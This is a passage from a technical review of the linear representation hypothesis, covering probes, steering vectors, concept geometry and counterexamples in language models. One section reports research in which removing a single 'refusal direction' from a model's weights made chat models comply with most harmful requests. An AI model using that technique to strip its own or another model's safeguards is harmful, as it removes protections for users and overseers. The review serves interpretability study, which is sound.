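In *The Structure of Relation Decoding Linear Operators in Large Language Models*, Christ, Csiszárik and colleagues (2025) conclude that maps fitted to single relations extract broad properties, such as gender or country, and do not encode the individual relations. They trained a map for each relation and applied it to the subjects of every other one. A map for the stereotyped gender of an occupation also worked for the gender associated with a university degree or a character trait, with about 65% of answers correct in each combination. Maps for relations with no shared property scored near zero on each other's subjects. The same pattern appeared in GPT-J, GPT-NeoX-20B and Llama-3.1-8B.

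The overlap helped them compress the maps. The 47 matrices for GPT-J hold about 788 million numbers, but a shared structure with fewer than one million gave more accurate answers than the Jacobian maps. Outside arithmetic, the structure could produce a map for a new relation only if its training set included a very similar one. After training on arithmetic relations such as "plus 6" and "times 9", it produced maps for unseen operations, and these were right 96% of the time on average. Unlike most relations between words, arithmetic relations are related to each other in a regular way.

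Rohweder and colleagues tested what each term of the map o ≈ βWs + b contributes. The constant b is the same for every subject, so only the matrix term varies with the subject. For 22 countries whose capital is not their largest city, they combined the constant from the "capital" map with the matrix from the "largest city" map. This hybrid produced 12 correct capitals, as many as the original map, while the constant alone produced none. The constant appears to select the relation, while much of the matrix appears to read out what the model associates with the country. In the reverse combination, correct answers fell from 12 to 8. With a matrix from a prompt about currencies, the hybrids gave 6 correct capitals and 5 correct largest cities, so the matrices are only partly interchangeable.

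## Concept directions in large language models

Hernandez and colleagues fitted maps from a subject to one of many possible answers. Many concepts have only two values, such as French or English, male or female, true or false. If the LRH holds for such a concept, one direction should be enough to detect its value, and one, possibly different, should be enough to change it. In 2023, Park and colleagues worked out when this is true and when the two directions are the same. Their analysis starts at the last step of a language model, where the model converts a vector into probabilities for the next word.

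### One definition for probing and one for steering

The model turns the text so far, x, into a context vector λ(x). Every word y in its vocabulary has a vector γ(y) of the same length, and

P(y | x) = exp(λ(x)·γ(y)) / Σ exp(λ(x)·γ(y′))

where the sum runs over the whole vocabulary. Park and colleagues define a concept by counterfactual pairs, which are words that differ only in that concept. For the concept male⇒female, the pairs include (king, queen) and (actor, actress).

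Their first definition concerns the word vectors. A concept W has a direction γ_W if, for every pair, the second word vector minus the first is a positive multiple of γ_W:

γ(queen) − γ(king) = a·γ_W, with a > 0

The multiple a may differ from pair to pair, so the displacements must be parallel but can differ in length. An exact word analogy would also require equal lengths.

This direction works as a probe. Dividing the probability of "queen" by that of "king" cancels the sum over the vocabulary, which leaves

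log [P(queen | x) / P(king | x)] = λ(x)·(γ(queen) − γ(king)) = a λ(x)·γ_W

If the next word is either "king" or "queen", a single dot product with γ_W determines which is more likely. The same direction works for the French equivalents, "roi" and "reine". A probe fitted to ordinary text can also detect concepts that are correlated with its target. For example, if the French texts in the sample are mostly about men, a probe for French will partly detect maleness.

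The second definition concerns context vectors. "He is the monarch of England" and "She is the monarch of England" lead to different odds of a female word but the same odds of a French one. A concept has a context direction λ_W if the difference between the vectors of any two such contexts is a positive multiple of λ_W.

This direction works as a steering vector. Adding cλ_W to the context vector raises the log-odds of "queen" over "king" by c·a·(λ_W·γ_W). It changes the log-odds of "roi" over "king" by a multiple of λ_W·γ_Z, where Z is the concept English⇒French. To change gender and nothing else, the vector must satisfy

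λ_W·γ_W > 0 and λ_W·γ_Z = 0

for every concept Z that can vary independently of W. Park and colleagues call such concepts causally separable. Gender and English⇒French are separable because all four combinations exist (king, queen, roi, reine). English⇒French and English⇒Russian are not, since a word cannot switch to both languages at once.

### Deriving the causal inner product

Park and colleagues use an inner product to convert the probe direction into the steering vector. Every inner product has the form ⟨u, v⟩ = uᵀMv, where M is a symmetric matrix with positive eigenvalues. They require that separable concepts be orthogonal:

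γ_Wᵀ M γ_Z = 0

The vector Mγ_W meets the two conditions for a steering vector: its dot product with γ_Z is zero for every separable concept Z, and its dot product with γ_W is positive. If there are enough separable concepts to span the space, only one direction meets both conditions, so λ_W = Mγ_W up to length.

Finding M from the concepts themselves would require thousands of concepts, so Park and colleagues also assume that the score of a randomly chosen vocabulary word on one concept is uncorrelated with its score on a separable concept. For example, knowing that a word is French reveals little about whether it refers to a woman.

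Let the columns of a matrix G be the word directions of d mutually separable concepts, each scaled to length one under the new inner product. Orthogonality then means GᵀMG = I, which gives M⁻¹ = GGᵀ. The scores of a random word are the entries of GᵀMγ. Since they are uncorrelated, their covariance is a diagonal matrix, written D⁻¹:

GᵀM Cov(γ) MG = D⁻¹, and therefore Cov(γ) = G D⁻¹ Gᵀ

The d entries of D remain free, and Park and colleagues have no principle for choosing them. They set D = I, so that Cov(γ) = GGᵀ = M⁻¹ and

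M = Cov(γ)⁻¹

Anyone with the model's word vectors can compute this by whitening the vectors (stretching the space until they vary equally in all directions) and then measuring ordinary angles.

In a two-dimensional example, "king" is at (0, 0), "queen" at (1, 0), "roi" at (1, 1) and "reine" at (2, 1). The gender direction is (1, 0) and the French direction is (1, 1), with an ordinary cosine of 0.71. The covariance of the four points has rows (0.5, 0.25) and (0.25, 0.25), and its inverse M has rows (4, −4) and (−4, 8). Under the inner product defined by M, the two directions are orthogonal. The steering vector for gender is M(1, 0) = (4, −4), which raises "queen" relative to "king" and leaves "roi" relative to "king" unchanged. Steering with (1, 0) would raise "queen" and "roi" equally relative to "king".

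### The tests on LLaMA-2

Park and colleagues tested the theory on LLaMA-2-7B, which has a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens and vectors of 4,096 dimensions. They used 27 concepts. Twenty-two came from a standard collection of analogies, such as verb⇒past tense and country⇒capital. Four were pairs of languages, and one was the step from a common word to a rarer synonym. Each concept had between four and 63 word pairs.

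For each pair, they estimated the concept's direction from the other pairs and measured how far the left-out pair pointed along it. They compared the results with those for 100,000 random word pairs. For 26 of the 27 concepts, the real pairs were much better aligned than the random ones. The exception was thing⇒part, with pairs such as (bus, seats). Even the better-aligned pairs were well short of parallel, and Park and colleagues expected the definition to hold only approximately.

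Most pairs of concepts were nearly orthogonal under the causal inner product, but related ones, such as the verb forms, were not. The ordinary inner product gave a similar pattern in LLaMA-2 but not in the newer Gemma-2B, where the causal inner product still produced it.

They next used the French⇒Spanish direction, which they had computed from word pairs, as a probe on Wikipedia passages. It separated French passages from Spanish ones, but the male⇒female direction did not. They then tested steering on 15 prompts that LLaMA-2 would continue with "king", such as "Long live the". Adding the male⇒female steering vector raised the odds of "queen" over "king" without changing the odds of "King" over "king". At a strength of 0.2, "queen" became the most likely next word. After "In a monarchy, the ruler is usually a", the most likely next word was "woman", with "queen" second, even at a strength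 of 0.4.

The steering test changes the final vector, and the only remaining computation is the dot product with the word vectors. When the word directions are roughly parallel, the result follows almost entirely from this formula, so the test is not fully independent evidence. It also provides no evidence about the middle layers, which Park and colleagues leave to other work.

### Categories and hierarchies

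Many concepts have no natural opposite. For example, no word differs from "dog" only in not being an animal. *The Geometry of Categorical and Hierarchical Concepts in Large Language Models* (Park, Choe and colleagues, 2024) extends the theory to such concepts. A vector ℓ for "animal" should make animal words more likely without changing the relative odds of mammal and bird words. Let g(y) be the whitened vector for the word y. Adding ℓ to the context vector changes the log-odds of "dog" over "eagle" by ℓ·(g(dog) − g(eagle)), so this dot product must be zero. All animal words therefore have the same dot product with ℓ, and with a suitable choice of origin, all other words have a dot product of zero with it.

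The shared value gives each vector a definite length, which makes it meaningful to subtract one from another. Park and colleagues prove that, if exact vectors exist, a hierarchy appears as right angles:

- animal ⊥ (mammal − animal)
- animal ⊥ (bird − mammal)
- (animal − plant) ⊥ (bird − mammal)

A set of alternatives such as mammal, bird, reptile and fish forms the corners of a polytope, in this case a tetrahedron.

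They tested this on Gemma-2B with 593 noun categories and 364 verb categories from WordNet, a database that arranges English words from general to specific. They fitted each category's vector on some of its words and projected the held-out words onto it. The theory predicts a scaled projection of 1 for words in the category and 0 for all others. Held-out nouns averaged close to 1, and random words averaged close to 0. The pattern disappeared when they shuffled the word vectors. Results on LLaMA-3-8B were largely similar.

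The right angles are weaker evidence than these projections. *Intricacies of Feature Geometry in Large Language Models*, an online critique of both papers, points out that random high-dimensional vectors are nearly orthogonal anyway. In d dimensions, their cosines typically differ from zero by about 1/√d, or 0.02 for Gemma-2B's 2,048 dimensions. Whitening pushes the word vectors further apart. In the critique's tests, nonsense categories (one contained "toaster", "penguin" and "jelly") produced the same right angles and polytopes, and so did the word vectors of an untrained model. Words for joy also appeared unrelated to words for sadness, although one would expect opposites to point in opposite directions.

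Park replied that the emotion plot had left out the vector for joy. When he estimated it, its cosine with sadness was 0.22. He agreed that the original experiments had too few baselines and described new ones. Pairing categories with random parents did not give right angles, so high dimension alone does not produce them. Shuffling the word vectors still gave right angles, as long as the parent category included the child's words.

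An idealised calculation shows why. Suppose every word in the parent category has a dot product with the parent vector p equal to p·p. If the child vector z is the average of some of those words, then p·z = p·p, so p·(z − p) = 0, whatever the words mean. Park therefore estimated parent and child from separate sets of words. Hierarchical orthogonality then held for the real vectors but not for the shuffled ones. The polytopes are weaker evidence, because almost any four points in a high-dimensional space form a tetrahedron.

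Orthogonality of this kind may not need a mechanism specific to hierarchies. Nava and Wyart (2026), in *Hierarchical Concept Geometry in Language Models Emerges from Word Co-occurrence*, start from the observation that words co-occur more often the closer they are in WordNet. They find that the average co-occurrence score falls roughly exponentially with the number of steps between two words, and they fit the curve

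f(n) = 1.967·e^(−1.235n)

In a small example tree, "organism" divides into "plant" and "animal", "plant" into "flower" and "tree", and "animal" into "bird" and "fish". Swapping the two branches below any node leaves the matrix of scores f(n) unchanged. Its eigenvectors can therefore be chosen so that each contrasts the two branches below one node, except for a few that depend only on depth. With the fitted curve, the plant–animal contrast has an eigenvalue of about 2.7 and the bird–fish contrast about 1.8. Embeddings built from such a matrix vary more along coarse divisions than fine ones. Nava and Wyart prove this ordering for balanced binary trees in which co-occurrence is positive and decreases with distance. They also found it in word2vec embeddings and in Gemma-2B's output word vectors.

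*The Lattice Representation Hypothesis of Large Language Models* describes concepts by their attributes instead of their member words. Each attribute, such as "can fly", has a direction d and a threshold τ, and an object with vector v has the attribute if v·d ≥ τ. The threshold divides the space in two, and a concept is the region where all its attributes hold. "Bird" might be the overlap of "can fly", "has feathers" and "lays eggs". Adding attributes narrows a concept. Any two concepts have a meet (their largest common subconcept) and a join (their smallest common superconcept), so the concepts form a lattice.

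By a standard theorem, any table of which objects have which attributes yields a lattice, even if the table is random, so the lattice's existence is not evidence about language models. The evidence is the accuracy of the table that the thresholds produce. In three models with seven or eight billion parameters, directions fitted to labelled objects recovered the attributes with F1 scores of 70–83%, compared with 45–50% for random directions. GPT-4o supplied the labels.

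Predicting which concept includes which was harder, with F1 scores of 57–77%. In one case, Mistral-7B on plants, a simple baseline that used average vectors did better (60.5% against 57.1%). The meets are also doubtful, because the meet of "dog" and "wolf" returned words such as "puppy" and "terrier", which are not wolves.

### What a probe can read and what the model uses

Word pairs and WordNet categories leave out some of the concepts that matter most for controlling a model. Nguyen and Leng (2025), in *Toward a Flexible Framework for Linear Representation Hypothesis Using Maximum Likelihood Estimation*, note that the falsehood of "The earth is flat" does not lie in any single word. Word pairs can also be ambiguous, since "king" and "queen" are neighbouring playing cards as well as monarchs. Nguyen and Leng instead run the model on pairs of contrasting prompts, subtract one prompt's hidden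 vector from the other's, scale each difference to length one and add up the results. Most work on the middle layers uses either such differences or a fitted probe.

In *Language Models Represent Space and Time* (2023), Wes Gurnee and Max Tegmark gave Llama-2 models the names of tens of thousands of places and recorded the vector at the last token of each name. They then fitted a linear regression, used as a probe, to predict latitude and longitude from these vectors. For the largest model, with 70 billion parameters, the probe explained about 91% of the variance in the coordinates of held-out places around the world. A probe for the years in which historical figures died explained about 84%. Results for places within New York City were much worse. Nonlinear probes were hardly better than linear ones.

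These figures show that the information is readable, but not that the model contains a map, because a regression can build coordinates from features such as "is in France". When Gurnee and Tegmark held out entire countries, their probes located places in those countries much less accurately, though still better than chance, so the probe had probably supplied part of the map. They also found individual neurons whose weights resemble the probe directions, which suggests that the model itself reads or writes along them. This evidence is less direct than changing the direction and seeing the answer change.

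In *The Geometry of Truth* (2023), Samuel Marks and Max Tegmark compiled lists of simple true and false statements, including 1,496 about which country a city is in. In LLaMA-2 models, a direction fitted on one list could separate true from false statements on lists about other subjects. They then asked the model to label Spanish–English translations as true or false. Adding a truth direction to the model's hidden vectors changed the labels, even when the direction had been fitted on the statements about cities.

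They compared two ways of finding the direction, subtracting the average vector of the false statements from that of the true ones and fitting a logistic regression, a standard linear probe. Both classified new statements about equally well, but the difference of averages was better at changing the model's labels. This makes sense because, if truth is correlated with another feature in the data, logistic regression tilts its weights to cancel that feature. This improves classification, but the weights no longer point in the direction the representation moves when truth changes. Nguyen and Leng cite another experiment on truthfulness in which steering with probe weights worked much worse than steering with activation differences.

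The strongest evidence that models use concept directions comes from the refusal vector in *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction* (2024). Arditi and colleagues studied 13 open chat models with up to 72 billion parameters. At each layer and token position, they computed a candidate vector by subtracting the average hidden vector for 128 harmless requests from the average for 128 harmful ones. They then chose among the candidates by their effect on refusals in a separate set of prompts.

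Removing the chosen direction from every layer made the models comply with most harmful requests, and adding the vector made them refuse harmless ones. After the direction was permanently removed from its weights, Llama-2-7B complied with about 80% of a standard set of harmful requests without a system prompt and about 23% with the default one. Scores on most tests of general ability hardly changed.

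These results do not show that the direction represents only refusal. Harmful and harmless requests differ in more than whether the model refuses them, and the selection procedure favored any vector that affected refusals. The results also do not rule out other effective directions.

### Why directions appear without being requested

The usual training loss does not reward linear structure, but models can still develop it. *Beyond the Black Box* (2026), a survey of theory on language models, describes a study of training checkpoints in which concepts related to trustworthiness became linearly separable early in pretraining. The formula for next-word probabilities partly explains this structure, because it makes the log-odds of any two words a linear function of the final vector. It does not explain why the direction from "king" to "queen" should match the one from "man" to "woman".

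Jiang, Rajendran and colleagues (2024), in *On the Origins of Linear Representations in Large Language Models*, give two reasons why linear representations arise. They assume that a set of yes-or-no concepts determines the next word, and that the context settles some of these concepts and leaves others open.

The first reason extends the equal-ratio argument for word analogies to language models. If the model gives "queen" against "king" the same odds as "woman" against "man" in every context that leaves gender open, the difference between the vectors for "queen" and "king" matches the difference between those for "woman" and "man" along every direction that those contexts span. The odds are equal if gender and royalty are statistically independent. In real text they often aren't. Texts about monarchs, for example, mention kings more often than queens.

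Their second reason does not need independence. After "She is the", with vector f₁, male words should have almost no probability, and after "He is the", with vector f₀, the same goes for female words. For each word pair with difference Δ, training then lowers

exp(−Δ·f₁) + exp(Δ·f₀)

No finite Δ brings this to zero, so gradient descent keeps making Δ longer. By a known theorem, the direction of Δ converges to the one that separates the two contexts by the widest margin. That direction depends only on f₁ and f₀, which are the same for every word pair, so the differences for all pairs become parallel.

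To prove this, Jiang and colleagues hold the context vectors fixed, isolate one part of the loss and take the limit of infinite training time. Because they treat each context as an entry in a lookup table, the result does not depend on the transformer architecture, but it does not cover the middle layers. They also argue that gradient descent tends to make the directions of independent concepts nearly orthogonal under the ordinary inner product. This fits Park and colleagues' observations of LLaMA-2 but not those of Gemma-2B.

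Liu and colleagues (2025) ask what a perfectly trained model must represent, however it was trained. If its probabilities are exactly right, then for any word y and a reference word y₀,

λ(x)·(γ(y) − γ(y₀)) = log P(y | x) − log P(y₀ | x)

With d words whose differences from y₀ are linearly independent, one can solve these equations for λ(x). The representation is then a linear function of log-probabilities. Liu and colleagues go on to replace the words with the hidden concepts that generated the text:

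λ(x) ≈ A·[log P(c | x)] + b

The bracket lists the log-probability, given the text, of every combination c of concept values. If what the text implies about one concept changes, the representation moves by A times the change in that list. This relationship connects steering vectors with probes. The concepts can have more than two values and can depend on one another in any way.

The replacement also requires that the context and next word together almost determine the concepts, and that individual words differ very little in what they imply about those concepts. The second condition is awkward because A is built from these differences between words. Liu and colleagues report results consistent with the theory in simulations and in the Pythia, Llama and DeepSeek-R1 model families. *All or None* (2024) addresses the worry that linearity might be an accident of one training run. It proves, according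 to *Beyond the Black Box*, that under certain conditions either all models with the same output probabilities have a given linear property or none do.

These accounts describe the end of training. In *How are linear representations learned?*, Yang, Saxe and Latham (2026) solve the whole course of training exactly for a much simpler network, which has two linear layers and learns from examples with two concepts, shape (square or circle) and colour (red or blue). Yang et al. measure how linearly the network represents shape by α, the cosine between the change in representation from circle to square among red examples and the same change among blue ones.

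Write shape and colour as s and c, each +1 or −1. Apart from a constant, the average representation is sa + cb + sce, where a, b and e are orthogonal vectors. The step from circle to square is 2(a + e) for red examples and 2(a − e) for blue ones, so

α = (1 − ν)/(1 + ν), with ν = |e|²/|a|²

The interaction vector e is the only thing that keeps shape from having a single direction. The same ratio can be computed for the raw inputs (ν_x) and for the outputs that the network has to produce (ν_y). Yang and colleagues prove that training ends at

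α = (1 − √(ν_x ν_y)) / (1 + √(ν_x ν_y))

If ν_x = 1, the raw inputs have no consistent shape direction. The network still reaches α = 0.67 with ν_y = 0.04, and α = 1 with ν_y = 0. Labels that give shape and colour as separate numbers have ν_y = 0, so training this network on them would produce parallel concept directions without a geometric loss.

The starting weights affect the course of training but not its end point. Components grow exponentially while they are small, so if the data favour shape over the interaction, shape becomes much stronger early on. Later its growth slows and the interaction catches up. Suppose ν_x ν_y = 0.25 and the two components start at equal strength. When shape reaches a strength of 1 (in units set by the penalty on the output weights), the exact solution gives α ≈ 0.90 if both started at 0.01 and more than 0.99 if they started at 0.0001. In both cases α eventually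 falls to 0.33. Stopping early can therefore give straighter concept directions than training to the end. Yang and colleagues also find that deeper networks reach higher α.

A higher α makes probes transfer better. If a probe fitted on red examples misclassifies 2.3% of blue ones at α = 1, the approximation predicts an error rate of 16% at α = 0.5, provided the spacing and noise of the blue examples stay the same.

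The exact solution assumes squared error, equal numbers of all four combinations, symmetric data and output weights that are always optimal for the current hidden layer, none of which describes a language model predicting words. For very wide nonlinear networks, Yang and colleagues show that the ReLU function, which sets negative values to zero, makes α depend more on the inputs and less on the targets. They also prove that concept directions are less parallel after the nonlinearity than just before it. This prediction held in the image model DINOv3 and the language model Gemma 4, where removing nonlinearities made the directions more parallel and improved the transfer of linear probes.

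## Where single directions fail

Most of the concepts in the experiments so far have two values or vary along a scale, but the days of the week form a cycle. If a network placed them in order along a line, Sunday and Monday would be at opposite ends, so keeping all neighbouring days equally close takes at least two dimensions. A network that represents the days this way is a counterexample to the one-dimensional form of the LRH.

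### Circles for days and months

In *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear*, Joshua Engels and colleagues searched for multi-dimensional features with sparse autoencoders. A sparse autoencoder is a small network that learns a large dictionary of vectors and reconstructs each hidden vector as a sum of a few of them. Its loss penalises both inaccurate reconstructions and the number of dictionary vectors in use. Four vectors could describe every point on a circle, but most points would need two of them at once. The autoencoder can lower its loss by learning many vectors that point to different parts of the circle and using one at a time. Neighbouring vectors then have a high cosine similarity, so the team grouped dictionary vectors by this similarity and examined what each group reconstructed.

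A two-dimensional group might still consist of two separate features. Engels and colleagues call a feature irreducible if no rotation or shift splits it into two statistically independent parts, or into parts that are never active together. A circle is irreducible because its coordinates constrain each other. When one is at its maximum, the other must be zero. The team scored 1,000 groups from GPT-2 on approximate versions of these conditions. The groups for days of the week, months of the year and years of the 20th century, which they had already noticed by eye, ranked 9th, 28th and 15th. They also found circles for days and months in Mistral 7B.

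A model that contains a circle does not necessarily use it. GPT-2 correctly answered only 8 of 49 questions such as "Two days from Monday is", while Mistral 7B answered 31 and Llama 3 8B answered 29. The two larger models did better on months, where Mistral answered 125 of 144 questions correctly and Llama answered 143.

To test whether the models use the circular representation of days, the team fitted a linear probe that maps a model's internal vector for day number α to the point (cos 2πα/7, sin 2πα/7). They replaced the point for the day in the question with the point for another day and set the rest of the vector to its average over all prompts. In the early layers of both larger models, this moved the output towards the new answer almost as much as replacing the entire vector did. When they also varied the point's distance from the circle's centre in Mistral, the answers suggested that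 the model reads the day from the angle.

The search found few other interpretable examples. Engels and colleagues do not know whether such features are rare or their method misses them.

### Two tenets of linearity

Chris Olah, one of the researchers behind *Toy Models of Superposition*, responded in Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2024). The original statement of the LRH, Olah writes, had mixed up two claims, that features are one-dimensional and that they behave linearly in the mathematical sense. Olah is willing to give up the first. The second consists of two tenets:

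- Composition as addition: a network represents several features together by adding their vectors.
- Intensity as scaling: a longer vector in the same direction means that the feature is stronger, or that the model is more confident of its presence.

A circle can satisfy both tenets. Each point on it has a direction from the centre, so a probe or steering vector for "Monday" can work as before. Engels and colleagues agree that their circles are linear in this sense, since each lies in a plane. Olah writes that if representations violated the tenets, it would be "back to the drawing board" for interpretability research.

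### Steering along a curve

Adding a steering vector moves a representation in a straight line. If the days of the week are evenly spaced around a circle of radius 1, Monday and Thursday are 154 degrees apart. The midpoint of the line between them is then only 0.22 from the centre, where no day is much nearer than the others. *Manifold Steering Reveals the Shared Geometry of Neural Network Representation and Behavior* (Wurgaft, Rager and colleagues, May 2026) compared this line with a path along the curve.

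Researchers gave Llama 3.1 8B questions such as "What day is four days after Monday?" and averaged the vectors at layer 28 for all questions with the same answer. They fitted a smooth curve through the seven averages in calendar order, then moved the representation from one day to another in 50 steps, either along the curve or along a straight line. Along the curve, probability shifted from Monday to Tuesday, then to Wednesday and Thursday. Along the straight line, it jumped between days that are not neighbours.

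The team also measured how much the output probabilities differed from those the model produces without intervention. For weekdays, the average distance was 0.34 along the curve and 0.93 along the line. For people's ages, the distances were 5.21 and 13.49. In a reverse experiment, they searched for hidden vectors that would produce a natural sequence of outputs. The resulting paths followed the fitted curve more closely than a straight line did.

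But both paths start and end at the same vectors, so an ordinary steering vector is enough to change Monday into Thursday, and the curve is better only at the points in between. Fitting the curve also requires knowing the order of the values. Wurgaft and colleagues tested the language model on concepts whose values are the answers, and they leave concepts such as refusal and sycophancy to future work.

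Their results don't show whether the points between two days mean anything. Olah had suggested that a model placing "midnight on Tuesday" between Tuesday and Wednesday would be evidence of a continuous feature. Engels and colleagues had seen something similar in Mistral, where "very early on Monday" was closer to Sunday than "very late on Monday" was.

In *Spokes, not a Ring*, Gupta, Fruengel and Heimersheim (2026) found a small shift of the same kind in Llama-3.1-8B. Clock times moved a day by at most 6.3 degrees, while neighbouring days were 44 to 60 degrees apart. Phrases about the weather, such as "very rainy", caused shifts of similar size. They then moved the weekday's vector halfway to the next day in prompts such as "The train leaves on Wednesday at around", which changed the predicted time by less than 0.02 hours. A step of the same size along a time-of-day direction outside the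 circle's plane changed it by one to two hours.

Gupta and colleagues also steered around the circle at layer 2 instead of layer 28. The output hardly changed near each day and changed quickly between days. The smooth transitions that Wurgaft and colleagues observed therefore depend on intervening close to the output. Gupta and colleagues conclude that the model has seven separate states arranged in a circle. They tested only weekdays, which are discrete, so a continuous concept such as colour might behave differently.

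Two of their other results fit Olah's tenets well. When a prompt made the day less certain, as in "Usually on Monday, sometimes on Tuesday", the vector mostly stayed on one day's ray and moved inwards. When the prompt made two days equally likely, the vector was 21–27% closer to the centre than when the prompt left no doubt about the day, as "intensity as scaling" predicts. The team also took excerpts of web text that ended in a weekday and replaced that day with each of the other six. The context mainly shifted all seven vectors together and did not rotate them, as "composition as addition" predicts.

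### Position stored as magnitude

A more serious counterexample comes from recurrent networks, which read a sequence one item at a time and update a hidden vector at each step. In *Recurrent Neural Networks Learn to Store and Generate Sequences using Non-Linear Representations*, Csordás, Manning and colleagues (2024) trained such networks to read up to nine random symbols, drawn from a set of 30, and then repeat them. After reading, the hidden vector has to contain the entire sequence. If the network followed the LRH, each position would have its own subspace, so "a in second place" and "a in third place" would be different directions.

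The smallest networks instead learned to use one direction per symbol and to mark the position by size. In simplified form, they store the sequence b, a, c as

h = b + 0.1a + 0.01c

The largest component is b, so the network outputs b first. It then receives its own output as input and subtracts b from the hidden vector, which leaves a as the largest component. Csordás and colleagues call this an onion representation because the network peels off one layer at a time.

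The sequence b, a, a would give b + 0.11a. Whether a is in third place depends on the second decimal digit of 0.11, which no linear formula can extract. The encoding also violates intensity as scaling, because the size of a component depends on the symbol's position, not on how strongly the symbol is present or how confident the network is.

Csordás and colleagues tested three hypotheses by editing the hidden vector to change a symbol and checking whether the network then output the edited sequence. The first edit replaces a subspace for each position, and the second replaces subspaces for pairs of neighbouring symbols. The third adds the difference between the new and old symbols' vectors, scaled according to position. The table shows how often each edit worked.

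| Hidden units | Subspace per position | Subspace per pair | Scaled by position |
|---|---|---|---|
| 48 | 0% | 1% | 83% |
| 64 | 0% | 1% | 87% |
| 128 | 1% | 54% | 89% |
| 256 | 18% | 97% | 91% |
| 512 | 91% | 100% | 95% |
| 1,024 | 100% | 100% | 94% |

Thirty symbols in nine positions make 270 combinations, too many for a network with 64 units to give each its own independent direction. Networks with 512 units can do so, and the linear edits work on them. The scaled edit works on them too, so its success alone does not prove that a network stores positions by magnitude. The evidence for onion representations in the small networks therefore depends on the failure of the linear edits there.

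Onion representations suit a sequence that the network reads out in order, but not information it needs to look up in any order. Csordás and colleagues did not look for them in transformers, but they argue that large language models may be under similar pressure, because these models represent an enormous number of features in relatively few dimensions.

### One direction, four tasks

John Hewitt (2026), in *Do Not Rely on the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, looked for counterexamples in common language models and ordinary steering goals. In the first experiment, published in November 2026, Hewitt used gradient descent to find a single steering vector v and four strengths α₁ to α₄, one for each of four tasks, such as writing with negative sentiment. Adding αᵢv steers the model towards task i and none of the others. The training objective rewarded the desired responses and penalized large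 changes to the model's output distribution.

If v were a direction for negative sentiment and scaling it controlled intensity, a larger multiple of v would make the text more negative. In Hewitt's experiment, a different multiple of v produces an unrelated behaviour, which contradicts the idea that scaling a direction controls intensity.

A simple case shows how a network can respond this way. Let x be the strength along v. Three ordinary ReLU units can compute

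ReLU(x − 1) − 2·ReLU(x − 2) + ReLU(x − 3)

This is zero up to x = 1, rises to 1 at x = 2, and is zero again from x = 3 onwards, so it responds to only one range of strengths. Four such combinations with different thresholds could trigger four tasks. Hewitt's models may do something quite different, but the example requires nothing unusual. It could not happen in this form at the last step of a language model, because there the log-odds of any two words change in proportion to the steering strength.

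In the second experiment, Hewitt found a vector v₁ that steers towards one task and a vector v₂ that steers towards another, but their sum v₁ + v₂ steers towards an unrelated third task. This contradicts the other tenet, composition as addition, under which the sum should have produced text with both properties. Three units are again enough to produce the effect, for example if the three tasks depend respectively on ReLU(x₁ − x₂), ReLU(x₂ − x₁) and ReLU(x₁ + x₂ − 1), where x₁ and x₂ are the strengths along v₁ and v₂. At strength 1, each vector alone activates only its own task, and both together activate only the third.

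One objection is that ordinary text may never produce these vectors, since gradient descent searches a space of thousands of dimensions for anything that meets the specification. The experiments would then show how a network responds to unfamiliar input rather than how it encodes concepts, which is what the LRH describes.

Hewitt sees no reason to consider the usual alternatives, such as differences of average activations, more natural than vectors found by gradient descent. An average over many activations is also an odd object in a high-dimensional space, and vectors found by gradient descent steer better and degrade the text less. Hewitt grants that there may be a formal definition of naturalness that excludes the counterexamples, and invites critics to propose one and show that it does.

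This is a good answer to anyone who assumes that a difference of averages must be one of the network's own features. It is less convincing as evidence about encoding, because a vector can steer well even if it moves the representation somewhere that no ordinary text would. One possible definition of naturalness would require steered vectors to lie where the model's own vectors lie. Gupta and colleagues applied a similar standard when they checked whether web text ever fills the gaps between weekdays. The distinction matters less to someone who uses steering to control a model, because they need to know what their vector does at the strength they use and what happens when they add a second one. Hewitt advises evaluating each intervention thoroughly rather than inferring its effects from linearity.

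### What each version still predicts

A 2024 post by Lewis Smith introduced the distinction between the strong LRH (all features are linear) and the weak LRH (only some are). Hewitt uses this distinction, as do Csordás and colleagues. A nonlinear feature would contradict the strong version but not the weak one.

Under the strictest version of the hypothesis, every feature has its own direction, so an analyst could list a network's features and treat each independently. The finding that the weekdays in the circle are separate states makes it more plausible to defend this version by counting them as seven features, but that list would omit their circular order. The interventions by Engels and colleagues indicate that the models use this order to answer questions.

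Olah's version allows features with several dimensions. It predicts that features will add when a text combines them and that their vectors will shrink as the model becomes less certain, and both predictions held for weekdays. The onion representations show that this version is false as a claim about all neural networks. It could still be true of the features that large language models form from ordinary text, but only if the vectors optimised in Hewitt's experiments do not count as features.

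The weak LRH predicts that some probes and steering vectors will work, as the refusal vector does. Hewitt's results are compatible with this, and Hewitt acknowledges that some directions may be truly linear, but the weak version gives no way to tell in advance which ones are. Researchers have to test each direction separately, as Lee and colleagues proposed. Hewitt's first experiment is a reason to specify the range of steering strengths in each test.

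Imposed geometry has the same limit. A geometric loss can place "plural" on a chosen axis in one layer, but it does not make later layers respond proportionally to changes along that axis. A designer who wants to use the axis to control the model has to test it at several strengths and together with other axes, or constrain the later layers too.

### Legible neurons

Several researchers have argued that language models already have interpretable axes in their individual neurons. A neuron here is one hidden unit of a feed-forward (MLP) layer. It computes a single number, its activation, and adds a fixed vector scaled by that number to the residual stream. Interpretability researchers had largely given up on neurons because many seemed to respond to unrelated things. One well-known neuron in an image network responded to both cats' faces and car fronts. The leading explanation was superposition,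 which implied that researchers would have to untangle the network with a second model, such as a sparse autoencoder, before studying it.

In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (October 2026), Nick Cammarata argued that this evidence had been misread. Cammarata, who works at the interpretability company Goodfire, had helped find the original examples. Preliminary audits of the language model Qwen3-32B treated each neuron's positive and negative activations as separate "poles". Roughly 90% of poles had one main job, another 7% or so had two related jobs, and 2–4% remained unexplained. Much of the apparent mixture comes from neurons expanding what they detect during training. For example, one neuron first detected "iy", then "diy", and then "do it yourself", which does not contain "iy". Cammarata cautions that the percentages depend on what counts as one job and on how weak an activation one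 considers.

Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, looked at what neurons add to the output as well as what activates them. One neuron in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct is active for both a password-cracking tool and the author of the fourth Gospel. The inputs are unrelated, but the neuron adds "John" for both, since the tool is called John the Ripper. In the cases they sampled, a neuron added two unrelated concepts at once about 1% of the time or less. Making a model get a fact wrong usually required changing many neurons, but most of these represented concepts related to the fact.

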